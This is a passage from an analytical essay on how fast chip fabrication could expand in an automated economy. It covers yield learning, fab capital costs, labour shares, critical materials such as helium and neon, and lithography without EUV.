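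There are also facts about a process that nobody knows yet. Intel's engineers found out that the length of the cooling hose mattered only by running wafers. Copying workers doesn't help here, because every copy lacks the same fact. A fab that reproduces a mature process has far fewer such facts to discover than a new node does, which helps to explain the good start in Arizona.

Better reasoning could still reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a round of trial wafers takes three months and removes half of the defects. Going from 0.5 to 0.1 defects per cm² then takes three rounds, or nine months. If AI engineers chose better trials and each round removed two-thirds of the defects, two rounds would be enough, saving three months. Running more wafers at once helps within a round, but a serious fault can hide a lesser one until the next round.

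### AI process control and simulated fabs

Chipmakers already have some of this help in the form of advanced process control, in which software uses measurements of wafers after one step to adjust the settings for the next wafers. Baudin, a former chip process engineer, notes in *Quality and Me (Part I)* that TSMC advertises AI, machine learning and advanced process control as the basis of its methods for raising yield. Wei's estimate of five to seven years therefore comes from a company that already uses such tools. This is some evidence against quick gains from the present kind of AI, but little evidence about later kinds, since TSMC started work on its current processes years before today's models existed.

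Automatic control is also in tension with Copy Exactly. A controller keeps a film at the right thickness by adjusting the machine, but Intel told its engineers not to compensate for differences this way. The adjustments could raise a fab's yield in the short term while making it less like the fab it was supposed to match. AI engineers could reduce this risk by recording every adjustment and continuously comparing sites.

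A virtual fab is a computer model that lets engineers try a change before making it. One kind models the flow of work. Intel was using such models in 1998 to test layouts, schedules and staffing, and said a simulation took minutes or hours, while a physical trial could take months or years. A single experiment in a working fab could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. These models can help engineers shorten queues and get more wafers out of the same machines, but they don't predict how a plasma will affect a film.

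The other kind of simulation models the physics and chemistry of each step. It can rule out many bad settings, so engineers have fewer to test on real wafers. But it needs either an accurate account of what happens inside the machine or plenty of data from similar conditions. Mature fabs have such data, but little exists for a new material or a redesigned machine. Simulation is therefore likely to help least with these, even though engineers have the most to learn about them.

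### Yield in an industry that keeps doubling

Slow yield learning hurts a fast-growing industry more than a slow-growing one, because a larger share of its fabs are new. If the number of fabs grows by 14% a year, the rate the industry now projects for its capacity, about one in eight is less than a year old, compared with half if the number doubles every year.

For illustration, suppose every fab starts at a yield of 2% and climbs steadily to 45%, the two values for the 8 cm² chip. The average over all fabs then depends on how long the climb takes and how fast the industry is growing:

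| Growth in the number of fabs | Share less than a year old | Average yield, one-year climb | Average yield, three-year climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% a year | 12% | 42% | 38% |
| Doubling every year | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Doubling about every four months | 86% | 21% | 9% |

Once growth is steady, the average yield stays constant, so chip output grows as fast as the number of fabs. Poor yield makes each chip more expensive but doesn't stop the doubling. If the number of fabs doubles every year and a new fab takes one year to reach mature yield, the industry needs about 1.4 times as many fabs as it would if all were mature. If a new fab takes three years, it needs about 2.2 times as many. These figures exclude the unfinished fabs that long construction times require.

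Fabs that copied a frozen process and started at full yield, as Intel reported for its 0.25-micron factories, would avoid the losses from yield learning. Those losses would return with a new node, because its first fabs would have no mature fab to copy. TSMC says a new process takes at least five years to develop. An industry doubling every four months would double 15 times in five years, so nearly all its fabs would be running a process developed before the expansion began, unless AI could also shorten development.

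## Rising fab costs and falling compute costs

A fab that copies a mature process avoids years of development, but its building and machines still cost money. The price of a leading fab has risen for decades while the price of computing has fallen. Both trends affect how quickly chipmaking can multiply, because each new fab ties up capital that could have built something else.

### Rock's law

Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a leading fab doubles about every four years, which is growth of 19% a year. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, publicised it in the 1990s and credited it to Arthur Rock, an early Intel investor. Moore's law is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *5 Commandments* (Ross, 2003) applies Rock's law to chipmaking tools rather than whole fabs.

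Chipmaking tools became more expensive very quickly. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that a typical machine cost about $12,000 when Intel set up its first plant in 1968. He expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years, a doubling about every three years. The newer machines handled wafers with 16 times the area, but no more of them per hour, so the tool cost per unit of wafer area had risen about sixtyfold.

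The cost of whole fabs has grown more slowly. The last column of this table starts from Moore's figure for 1995 and doubles it every four years. No figure is adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Fab | Cost ($ billion) | Rock's law ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Leading plants under construction | over 2 | 2 |
| 2003 | Typical leading fab | 2 | 8 |
| 2007 | Intel's Fab 32 | 3 | 16 |
| 2012 | TSMC's Fab 15 | over 9 | 38 |
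| 2021 | Samsung's planned fab in Taylor, Texas | 17 | 181 |
| 2026 | A 2nm fab | 25–35 | 431 |

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern collected the figures for 2003 to 2012 in *Slowing Moore's Law*. Community Impact (2021) reported Samsung's plan, and the latest range is from TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). Fab costs have doubled about every eight years since 1995, and about every six since 2003. They hardly rose between 1995 and 2003, partly because tools began to process more wafers per hour. Gwern quotes Ross as saying that the rate rose from 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s to 40 or 50.

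The series is approximate because fabs have no standard size. According to Strategic Partnerships, Terafab's $119 billion would pay for four phases, or about $30 billion each. TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* puts the cost of four 1.4nm fabs in Taiwan at $48.5 billion, or about $12 billion each, but the four together may make just 50,000 wafers a month.

Moore worried that costs were rising far faster than the industry's revenue, and thought the pace of progress would come to depend on money. He said he would be surprised if chips ever made up much more than 1% of world output. Chips have now reached about that share. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, puts chip sales in the first quarter of 2026 at $299 billion, or $1.2 trillion a year in a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. A fully automated economy could devote a larger share to chips, but it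 would still need a source of capital.

### Why a dearer fab can make cheaper chips

Wright's law is the general name for the learning effect that Irwin and Klenow measured in memory chips: each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by a fixed share. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, described the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. If the share is *p*, then after *n* doublings

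unit cost = starting cost × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At Irwin and Klenow's learning rate of 20%, five doublings of cumulative output cut unit cost by about two-thirds. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) describes Moore's law as a learning curve. Rhines (2019), in *Predicting Semiconductor Business Trends After Moore's Law*, uses learning curves to predict cost or revenue per transistor.

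Rock's law and Wright's law are compatible, since Rock's law concerns the cost of a factory while Wright's law concerns the cost of each unit it makes. Ross argued that even a $100 billion fab would be economical if someone could raise the money and the fab made transistors cheaply enough to undercut a competing fab that cost $10 billion.

The table compares a plant for the 0.25-micron process with a 2nm fab today. Moore put the cost of plants then under construction at over $2 billion, for about 5,000 200-millimetre wafers a week. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* estimates $25–35 billion for a 2nm fab that starts about 20,000 300-millimetre wafers a month. For the chips, the table uses Intel's Pentium II (7.5 million transistors and about 25 watts on 1.2 cm²) and Nvidia's H100 (80 billion transistors and 700 watts on 8.1 cm²). It counts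 every chip as working.

| | 0.25-micron plant, mid-1990s | 2nm fab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 billion | $30 billion |
| Wafer area per year | 82 million cm² | 170 million cm² |
| Transistors per cm² | 6 million | 10 billion |
| Transistors per year | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Capital per million transistors a year | $4 | 1.8 cents |
| Capital per cm² a year | $24 | $180 |
| Capital per watt of chips a year | $1.20 | $2 |

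The newer fab costs 15 times as much and makes over 3,000 times as many transistors, so the capital cost per transistor has fallen more than 200-fold. The true fall is larger because the H100's process is older and less dense than 2nm.

Most of this fall came from making transistors smaller, and little of it from learning to make the same chip more cheaply. Moore estimated that the cost of a transistor had dropped ten-million-fold by 1995. If learning cut the cost by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a drop that large would take 72 doublings. Even starting from a single transistor, the industry would have had to make about 5 × 10²¹ of them, the yearly output of about nine million 0.25-micron plants.

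Replication depends on the capital needed per unit of compute produced each year. Over thirty years, capital per operation has fallen enormously, because newer chips have more transistors and switch them faster. Capital per watt has risen by about two-thirds in nominal terms, but has probably fallen slightly after inflation. If energy ends up limiting compute, capital per watt shows how much fab capital it takes to use a given supply of power.

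The Bernstein estimate for Terafab works out at $5–13 per watt, well above the $2 in the table, which does not account for faulty chips, memory or packaging. On Binder's assumption that 400 watts of current servers match one human brain, the capacity to produce one brain-equivalent per year requires $2,000–5,200 of fab capital, much less than the $30,000 he allows for a robot body. If an AI worker needed a thousand times as much compute, the fab capital would be $2–5 million and chips would make up most of the cost of the workforce.

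### Where cost per transistor stopped falling

Cost per transistor seems to have stopped falling reliably at the 28nm node, which entered production around 2011. A consultant whom Gwern quotes predicted in 2012 that each logic gate, a small group of transistors, would cost more at 20nm, and perhaps at 14nm, than at 28nm. One reason was double patterning, in which a fab prints a fine layer in two passes because its scanners cannot print lines that close together in one. New Electronics' *The economics of chip manufacture on advanced technologies* explains that the fab must then either process half as many wafers at that stage or buy twice as much equipment.

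EUV machines made many of those extra passes unnecessary, but they are also expensive. Live in the Future (2026) also dates the reversal to 28nm, and reports that a 2nm wafer costs 50% more than a 3nm wafer but holds only 15–23% more transistors per unit area. That makes each transistor 22–30% more expensive. A forum post on SemiWiki, citing media reports, gives prices of about $20,000 for a 3nm wafer and $30,000 for a 2nm wafer. These prices include TSMC's profit at a time of shortage, so production costs may have risen less. Designs that use simpler arithmetic or move less data can also keep lowering the cost of each operation.

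Wafer prices also show that a new fab would take years to pay for a copy of itself. At $30,000 a wafer, the $30 billion fab takes in $7.2 billion a year, or 24% of its cost. With a two-year lag between investment and revenue, an industry of such fabs would take about four years to double, even if it had no expenses, nothing wore out and it reinvested everything. TSMC's accounts suggested about two years, probably because the company also earns money from older fabs that cost less to equip. If the Taiwanese 1.4nm fabs cost $48.5 billion for 50,000 wafers a month, an industry of them would double in about three years at the same wafer price.

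### Research that nobody has to repeat

The research needed for each new node has grown as well. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) measures this research as spending by chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, divided by the wage of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year, but by 2014 sustaining that rate took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, halving every ten years.

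An industry that copies a fixed process avoids most of this cost, since a thousand fabs can use the same research as one. It can also reuse chip designs. Gwern's consultant expected a complex 14nm chip to cost $200–500 million to design, and that cost is the same whether a fab makes a thousand chips or a billion. Raising yields at new fabs and expanding the supply of machines would still take engineering work.

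Splitting Infinity's essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, which its author calls rambling and uncertain, describes what might happen if chips stopped improving, perhaps in 30 years. Chipmaking technology becomes available to almost any country after about ten years, as trade secrets spread and experienced staff change jobs. If the technology stopped improving, every country could catch up, and competition would lower prices. Owners could also keep chips for decades, because newer ones would be no better.

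Longer-lasting chips would help little during rapid growth. If output doubles every year, chips more than five years old make up only about 3% of all chips ever made, so scrapping them hardly reduces the stock. But once growth stops, the same fabs could maintain four times the stock if chips lasted twenty years instead of five.

If fabs keep using a fixed process, operations per joule stop improving. Keeping the process fixed could still make sense during an industrial explosion, since the number of fabs might double several times before a better node was ready. Once the energy supply could no longer grow, a more efficient node would be worth researching, because it would be the main way left to get more computing from the same power.

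### What automation could take out of the price

Fabs employ few people, and labour is a small share of their costs. A 2005 study that Gwern quotes put it at 16% in American fabs with 200-millimetre wafers and under 10% in those with 300-millimetre wafers. TSMC's planned $22.6 billion fab in Texas would employ 2,099 people at an average of about $136,000, or $285 million a year, Tom's Hardware reports. If the equipment lasts five years and the buildings twenty, wages would be 8% of wages and depreciation combined. Terafab would employ just over 3,000 people, according to Strategic Partnerships, or about one for every $40 million invested.

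Far more people work on building the fab and its machines. TSMC's application divides the cost into $8.6 billion for buildings and $14.0 billion for machinery and equipment, similar to Samsung's split of $6 billion and $11 billion in 2021. The table divides these costs further, assuming that a construction worker costs $100,000 a year and that equipment makers keep half of the price to cover research, overheads and profit, roughly as ASML does.

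| Part of the $22.6 billion | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Construction labour (about 29,500 worker-years) | 3 |
| Building materials and other construction costs | 5.6 |
| Equipment makers' research, overheads and profit | 7 |
| Parts, materials and labour in the equipment | 7 |

The number of construction workers comes from a consultant's model and may be too high, since Intel expected its Fab 42 to take 10.5 million hours of labor, or about 5,000 worker-years. The equipment makers' share may also be too high, because the equipment budget includes power, water and ventilation systems, whose makers face more competition than ASML does.

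Much of the rest is wages paid further up the supply chain. Labour earns about two-thirds of income in the economy as a whole. If that also holds for the materials and parts, labour accounts for about $11 billion, or half, of the fab's price. If robot labour cost 8% of a human wage, which is Binder's figure, full automation would bring the price down to about $12 billion. Competition among equipment makers could lower it further. If wafer prices stayed the same, the self-financed doubling time would fall from about four years to two and a half.

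A sceptic could reply that fabs are expensive because their processes are complex, and cheap labour doesn't make those processes simpler. The history of tool prices supports this. American wages rose only about fourfold while Moore's machines became a thousand times more expensive, so the machines must have needed far more work or far more expensive parts. If robot labour costs 8% of a human wage, a process that takes twelve times as many hours of work as today's would cost about the same.

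Complexity is expensive largely because people have to deal with it. An EUV scanner costs about $1,500 per kilogram, far more than its metal and glass, and much of the difference pays for skilled work. Robots could do that work more cheaply, which would make each tool cheaper. But chips would still need as many layers and as many passes through the scanner, each of which takes machine time, so a fab would need as many tools unless engineers simplified the process or made the tools faster.

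## Critical materials and chemicals

A fab's machines last for years, but every wafer uses up gases, acids, coatings and metals. If the number of fabs is to keep doubling, supplies of all of these have to double too. A material can be scarce for four reasons:

- The ground holds too little that miners can reach at a tolerable cost.
- Producers obtain it only as a by-product, so its supply follows demand for something else.
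- The raw material is common, but few plants can make it pure enough.
- One country, company or site supplies most of it.

Most material shortages in chipmaking have occurred because the material was a by-product of another process, purification capacity was limited, or supply depended on one source. New plants and suppliers can usually relieve these shortages eventually, but a lack of ore would be harder to fix.

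### Quartz, photoresists and fluorine

Wafer makers melt polysilicon in quartz crucibles. The molten silicon slowly dissolves the crucible, so any metal in the quartz ends up in the crystal. Quartz is one of the most common minerals, but very little of it is pure enough for this use. Most of the quartz that is pure enough comes from the area around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Estimates of the area's share range from 70% to 90%.

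In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the town and stopped both of its quartz producers, but they were working again within weeks. Buyers had stocks, and no large chipmaker reported losing output, though a year-long closure would have been a harder test. Crucible makers can also use synthetic silica, which costs more but needs only purified silicon compounds and oxygen. An economy that can build chemical plants will therefore not run out of crucibles permanently, though it may have to wait for the plants to be built.

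Japanese firms make about nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. Its organic ingredients are not rare, but making it pure and consistent enough is difficult. In early 2019 a bad batch ruined so many of TSMC's wafers that the company cut its revenue forecast for the quarter by about $550 million. A fab that changes supplier has to test the new photoresist on real wafers and may have to repeat some of the work of raising its yield.

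Fabs use hydrofluoric acid to clean wafers and etch oxide films, and fluorine-containing gases to clean chambers and carry tungsten to the wafer. Miners produce nearly ten million tonnes of fluorspar, the main fluorine ore, each year, mostly for refrigerants, aluminium and steel. Fabs need only a small amount of fluorine, but it must be extremely pure. When Japan restricted exports of hydrofluoric acid and some photoresists to South Korea in July 2019, Korean chipmakers ran down their stocks, found other suppliers and kept their fabs running.

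### Neon after 2022

Fabs use a lot of argon, which is plentiful because it makes up nearly 1% of the air. They also need four scarcer gases. Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, a summary by the US Geological Survey (USGS), gives these figures for 2025:

| Gas | Typical use in a fab | World output | Chips' share of US use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | Cooling wafers, finding leaks | 190 million m³ | up to 17% |
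| Neon | Filling the lasers in non-EUV lithography machines | 800 million litres | 32% |
| Krypton | Producing light in some of those lasers | 110 million litres | 67% |
| Xenon | Etching | 12 million litres | 36% |

The helium share includes fibre optics and other uses that need a controlled atmosphere. Chips' share of world use is probably higher for all four gases, because most fabs are in Asia.

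Neon makes up 18 parts per million of the air. Large air separation plants, many of them built to supply steelworks with oxygen, collect it as a by-product. Before 2022, two Ukrainian firms purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, much of it from Russian steelworks. Both stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and prices rose several-fold. Chipmakers used their stocks, recycled gas from their lasers and bought from other suppliers, and no large chipmaker reported a shutdown for lack of neon.

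American data support this. Goodin reports that the country's neon consumption rose every year, from 180 million litres in 2021 to 230 million in 2025, although supply from Russia and Ukraine was still limited that year. Neon, a by-product, became scarce because two purification firms closed, and other firms filled the gap.

### The helium disruption of 2026

Helium collects underground as radioactive elements decay, and producers extract nearly all of it from natural gas. According to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, fabs use it to cool wafers, detect leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive gases. The American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor says that 40–50% of its machines and hundreds of its process steps need helium, according to a Vietnamese news report, Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*.

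In early March 2026, Iranian strikes halted production at Ras Laffan, the site that makes all of Qatar's helium, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked shipments. Qatar had made 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that prices soon rose by 40–100%. In the autumn, a former gas company executive quoted by Báo Hà Tĩnh said that the spot price had tripled.

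Asian chipmakers were badly exposed. South Korea had bought nearly 65% of its helium from Qatar the year before (Jacobs, *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*), and Taiwan had bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports there, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Other countries then worsened the shortage by restricting exports. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April (La Nación, *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*), and Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, mentions a temporary Chinese export ban.

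The effect on output is much less clear than the effect on prices. In March a sales manager at VAT, a Swiss maker of components for chip equipment, said the shortage was already affecting production at his company and others, according to Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026). A consultant in the same report warned that chipmakers might have to slow or stop production. Eight months later, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company closing a plant. One of Polar's three suppliers had restricted its deliveries. SK Hynix, a large memory maker, had said there was almost no chance of an effect, and TSMC expected no significant effect in the short term. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to reassure customers, so they may not have reported small losses, but widespread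 fab closures would have been hard to hide.

The quantities help explain why fabs kept running. Chipmaking uses about a fifth of the world's helium, or 38 million cubic metres a year, according to a gas industry association cited by Báo Hà Tĩnh. Without Qatar's supply, the world still had about 127 million cubic metres. Helium is a tiny part of a chip's cost, so chipmakers can outbid buyers who use it for balloons. Taiwan also changed suppliers quickly. The American share of its purchases of helium and similar gases rose from under 4% in 2025 to nearly 60% in the first half of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *晶片製造少不了 供應卻吃緊 美能源部將氦氣列關鍵材料清單*, a Taiwanese report.

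Diverting helium from these less urgent uses would not support much growth in chip production. If chip output doubled twice with no change in helium use per chip, fabs would need 152 million cubic metres a year, more than the world produced without Qatar. Stockpiles offer limited protection because liquid helium boils away in its shipping containers after about 45 days. Qatar expects repairs at Ras Laffan to take at least three years, and refining capacity and slow permits limit expansion in the United States.

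### Chinese export controls

China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Gallium compounds go into radio chips, power chips and lasers, while AI processors are mostly silicon. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in August 2023, banned sales to the United States in December 2024, and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025.

American buyers paid about a third more per kilogram for gallium metal in 2025 than in 2024, but they imported more than twice as much. Reported consumption rose slightly, from 18,700 to 19,000 kilograms. Much of the metal probably came from China through other countries, since almost nobody else makes it. Consumption in 2025 was worth about $11 million, so a stockpile would be cheap.

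The supply of some by-products, gallium for example, can grow a great deal. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 parts per million of gallium. Binder puts bauxite mining at 450 million tonnes a year, which would contain 22,500 tonnes of gallium, but refiners recover only about 900 tonnes. Plants outside China, Japan and Russia have about 100 tonnes of idle yearly capacity, five times American consumption. If aluminium production doubled along with the rest of industry, the potential gallium supply would double too.

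Germanium comes from certain zinc ores and coal deposits. Fabs use it as a gas to make some transistors, but in the United States more of it goes into fibre optics and infrared lenses. Silicon or gallium arsenide can replace it in some electronics. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, reports that Chinese exports of the metal fell from about 36,700 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,500 in the same months of 2025. The average European price roughly tripled between those years, to $4,100 a kilogram. United States imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, while imports of germanium dioxide rose by about half. China's export controls clearly reduced trade in germanium, but there is little sign that they reduced the number of chips made.

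Tungsten, which connects transistors to the wiring above them, also became more expensive. China restricted exports of some tungsten products in February 2025, and the price of ore concentrate in Rotterdam rose from $266 to $551 per unit during the year, according to USGS's *Tungsten* (2026). Most tungsten goes into cutting tools and other hard-wearing parts. Some memory makers have begun to replace the tungsten in their chips with molybdenum.

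Tantalum forms a thin barrier that keeps copper wires from contaminating the silicon. USGS's *Tantalum* (2025) forecast that new American fabs would increase demand for tantalum in this coating and in capacitors. According to USGS's *Tantalum* (2026), American consumption rose by 58% in 2025, to 890 tonnes, while the price of ore rose only from $170 to $180 a kilogram. Supply seems to have kept up easily, at least with an increase of this size.

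### Poorer ores and the mineralogical barrier

Fabs also depend on the metals in their buildings, machines and power lines. Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* how much harder these would be to mine as the economy grew. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the stock of capital takes about 800 million tonnes more. Miners take the best ore first. As the grade falls, they have to process more rock for each tonne of metal, and Binder assumes that capital needs rise in proportion:

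capital per tonne of metal ∝ 1 / ore grade

| Size of the economy | Grade of the copper ore | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| Twice today's | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| Five times | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

For the first several doublings, Binder expects mining to need two to three times as much capital per tonne for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, and about 1.5 times as much for iron and other ores. Together these increases lower the growth rate by about 0.02 per year, from 0.79 to 0.77, which adds about eight days to a doubling time of ten and a half months. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc account for little of the decrease, since doubling their capital needs lowers the growth rate by only about 0.002. Binder thinks the 0.02 estimate is too high, because manufacturers would switch to cheaper materials. Oil and gas depletion has a much larger effect in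 his model.

Arndt and Philibert (2025) are more optimistic about ore. They point out that known copper reserves have kept growing, and argue that these reserves can support the expected rise in demand with only a small fall in grade. They also say that better technology has let miners use poorer ore without much more energy. Binder, however, cites Chilean copper mines, where grades fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013 while energy use rose by 46%. Arndt and Philibert also forecast growth similar to that of recent decades, so we can infer little from their work about an economy that doubles every year.

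The energy needed to extract scarce metals may also jump below a certain ore grade. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that metals such as copper, nickel, gold and silver occur in two forms. A small part forms separate mineral grains, which miners can crush out of the rock and collect. The rest is scattered atom by atom through common minerals, and a plant has to break down the rock chemically to get it out. Few rocks fall in between. Binder estimates that crossing this "mineralogical barrier" multiplies the energy needed by 100 to 1,000. For copper, the barrier probably lies near a grade of 0.1%. Abundant metals such as iron, aluminium and magnesium have no such barrier.

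Copper would run short fairly soon. If the economy grew tenfold, which takes a little over three doublings, Binder's rule implies that it would need another 7.2 billion tonnes of copper. That is more than the 5–6 billion tonnes he estimates for total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits. He warns that his smooth estimates probably become unreliable at about this size. His main solution is to replace copper with aluminium. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Aluminium motors are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones.

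Some metals are harder to replace. Dysprosium helps strong magnets work at high temperatures, which matters for compact robot motors. Motors without rare earths exist but perform worse. Dysprosium occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners might have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium and throw most of it away. Binder estimates that mining it would take seven times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times as large.

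A commenter on Binder's series calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the world economy produces. This is plausible even for gold alone. Common rock contains about 0.004 grams of gold per tonne, so matching the 3,300 tonnes that mines now produce each year would require more than 800 billion tonnes of rock. At $150 per tonne of rock, this would cost about $120 trillion, roughly the world's yearly economic output.

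The commenter granted that people would use less gold as its price rose, but noted that it is fairly important in electronics. Chip packages use it for fine wires and for contacts that must not corrode, though packaging firms have replaced gold wire with copper in many products. Electronics use less than a tenth of the gold sold each year, and people already hold over 200,000 tonnes, mostly as jewellery and bars. Those stocks would help for several doublings. After that, chipmakers would have to do almost entirely without gold, which seems possible but would mean testing new materials for every use.

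### A thousand times as many wafers

Ten doublings would multiply chip output about a thousandfold. Estimates of use per wafer help show which materials could support that. If chipmakers now process the equivalent of 115 million 300-millimetre wafers a year, the 38 million cubic metres of helium they use comes to a third of a cubic metre, or 56 grams, per wafer. If chips take 32% of the world's neon, the same share as in the United States, each wafer uses 2.2 litres, or about 2 grams.

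The copper in a chip's wiring can be estimated from the wiring's thickness. A solid copper film 10 micrometres thick over a whole wafer would weigh 6.3 grams, and real wiring is mostly thinner and has gaps. The table compares a thousandfold increase with present supply.

| | Use per wafer | Yearly use at 1,000 times the output | World supply today | Remaining stock | Years the stock would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
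| Helium | 0.33 m³ | 38 billion m³ | 190 million m³ | 40 billion m³ in known gas fields | 1 |
| Neon | 2.2 litres | 256 billion litres | 800 million litres | 72,000 trillion litres in the air | about 280,000 |
| Copper (wiring on the chip) | 6.3 g | 730,000 tonnes | 23 million tonnes | 980 million tonnes of reserves | about 1,300 |

Supplying enough neon would take hundreds of times as many separation plants as exist today, but the air contains enough of it, especially as used neon returns to the air. The copper on the chips would take only 3% of present mine output, but the data centres and their power supplies would need much more. At an illustrative 25 tonnes of copper per megawatt, installing a terawatt of chips a year would take 25 million tonnes, more than all the world's mines now produce, and that excludes any new solar farms. Designers would have to use aluminium for most of the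 heavy cables.

Tantalum could run short even though each wafer needs very little. Barrier layers with a combined thickness of 50 nanometres across a whole wafer contain 0.06 grams of tantalum. Making a thousand times as many wafers as today would take nearly 7,000 tonnes a year, almost eight times total American consumption in 2025. Coating machines also waste part of what they use, so the real requirement would be higher. Cobalt and ruthenium can replace some of the tantalum, but ruthenium is even rarer.

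Helium supply has the least room to grow. If chip output doubled every year and fabs kept using as much helium per unit of output as they do now, they would use about 39 billion cubic metres in ten years, nearly everything in the known fields. Replacing natural gas with solar power would make the shortage worse, because helium production would fall along with gas production. Some new wells produce helium without natural gas, but so far they add little.

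Fabs can recycle helium. Goodin says large users seldom do, though closed systems are becoming more common. Recovering 90% would delay exhaustion by a little over three doublings of chip output. If output held steady at a thousand times today's level, recovering 99% would cut yearly use to 380 million cubic metres, twice what the world now produces. The known fields would then last about a century.

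Goodin notes that other rare gases can replace helium where a fab only needs an inert atmosphere. Replacing helium for cooling is harder, and a physicist told Marketplace that neon might cost 10,000 times as much, although that reflects today's small neon industry. Helium could also be extracted from air, which contains about 5 parts per million. With 99% recovery, a chip industry a thousand times larger would have to process about five times as much air for helium as for neon.

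Shortages of quartz, photoresists, fluorine chemicals and neon are likely to delay growth rather than stop it, because more purification plants can increase the supply. The same could be true of gallium if its recovery keeps pace with aluminium production, though bauxite could yield far less than a thousand times today's gallium output. Helium could limit chip output within about ten doublings if fabs kept using it as they do now, and copper could limit data centre construction sooner if builders did not switch to substitutes.

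## Simpler chips and their energy penalty

If the most advanced chip factories are too hard to copy, an automated economy could make simpler chips instead. EUV scanners and years of process development are obstacles mainly for the newest nodes, and older chips can also run AI models. But older chips use more energy per operation, so the same power supply supports less computing.

The energy penalty depends on how old a chipmaking process the economy uses. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, an accelerator released in 2020, on a 7nm process without EUV, and AI companies trained many large models on A100s. A chip from the 1990s would be far easier to make but would use far more energy for the same computation.

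### Older light, used once or several times

The simplest lithography machines still on sale use ultraviolet light at 365 nanometres, which ordinary lenses can focus in air. Canon's versions print features as small as around 350 nanometres, and its machines that use 248-nanometre light can reach 90 nanometres (Canon, 2020). A recent 365-nanometre model prints 130 of the 200-millimetre wafers an hour (Canon, 2024). Chips with features this large can control motors and switch power, which is much of what a robot body needs, but they are very poor AI processors.

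Without EUV, the finest patterns come from deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. One exposure can print lines about 80 nanometres apart. For closer spacing, a fab can print the layer in two passes. It can also coat the sides of each line and then remove the line, leaving two thin walls. Doing this twice gives four lines for every one printed.

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has taken this method furthest with its N+3 process. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that the metal lines in an N+3 chip from a Huawei phone are 32.5 nanometres apart. Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab* puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 108 million of TSMC's N6, which uses some EUV. The method requires more masks and more etching, and some layers apparently need four exposures,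 according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that yields on N+3 will be too low for data-centre processors, which are much larger than phone chips. Huawei has AI accelerators made without EUV, but they use SMIC's previous process, N+2, according to Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025).

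Repeated patterning removes the need for EUV scanners but not the dependence on ASML. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that all of China's 7nm and 14nm capacity uses ASML's DUV machines. He is confident that China will make its own DUV machines by 2030 and guesses that it will make about 100 a year, while ASML already makes hundreds.

### Stamps, electron beams and X-rays

Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned mask into the coating on the wafer, like a stamp, instead of projecting an image onto it. It therefore doesn't need a special light source or precision lenses or mirrors. But the mask's pattern has to be as fine as the chip's, whereas an EUV scanner shrinks its mask's pattern fourfold. The mask can also pick up dirt or wear out because it touches the wafer.

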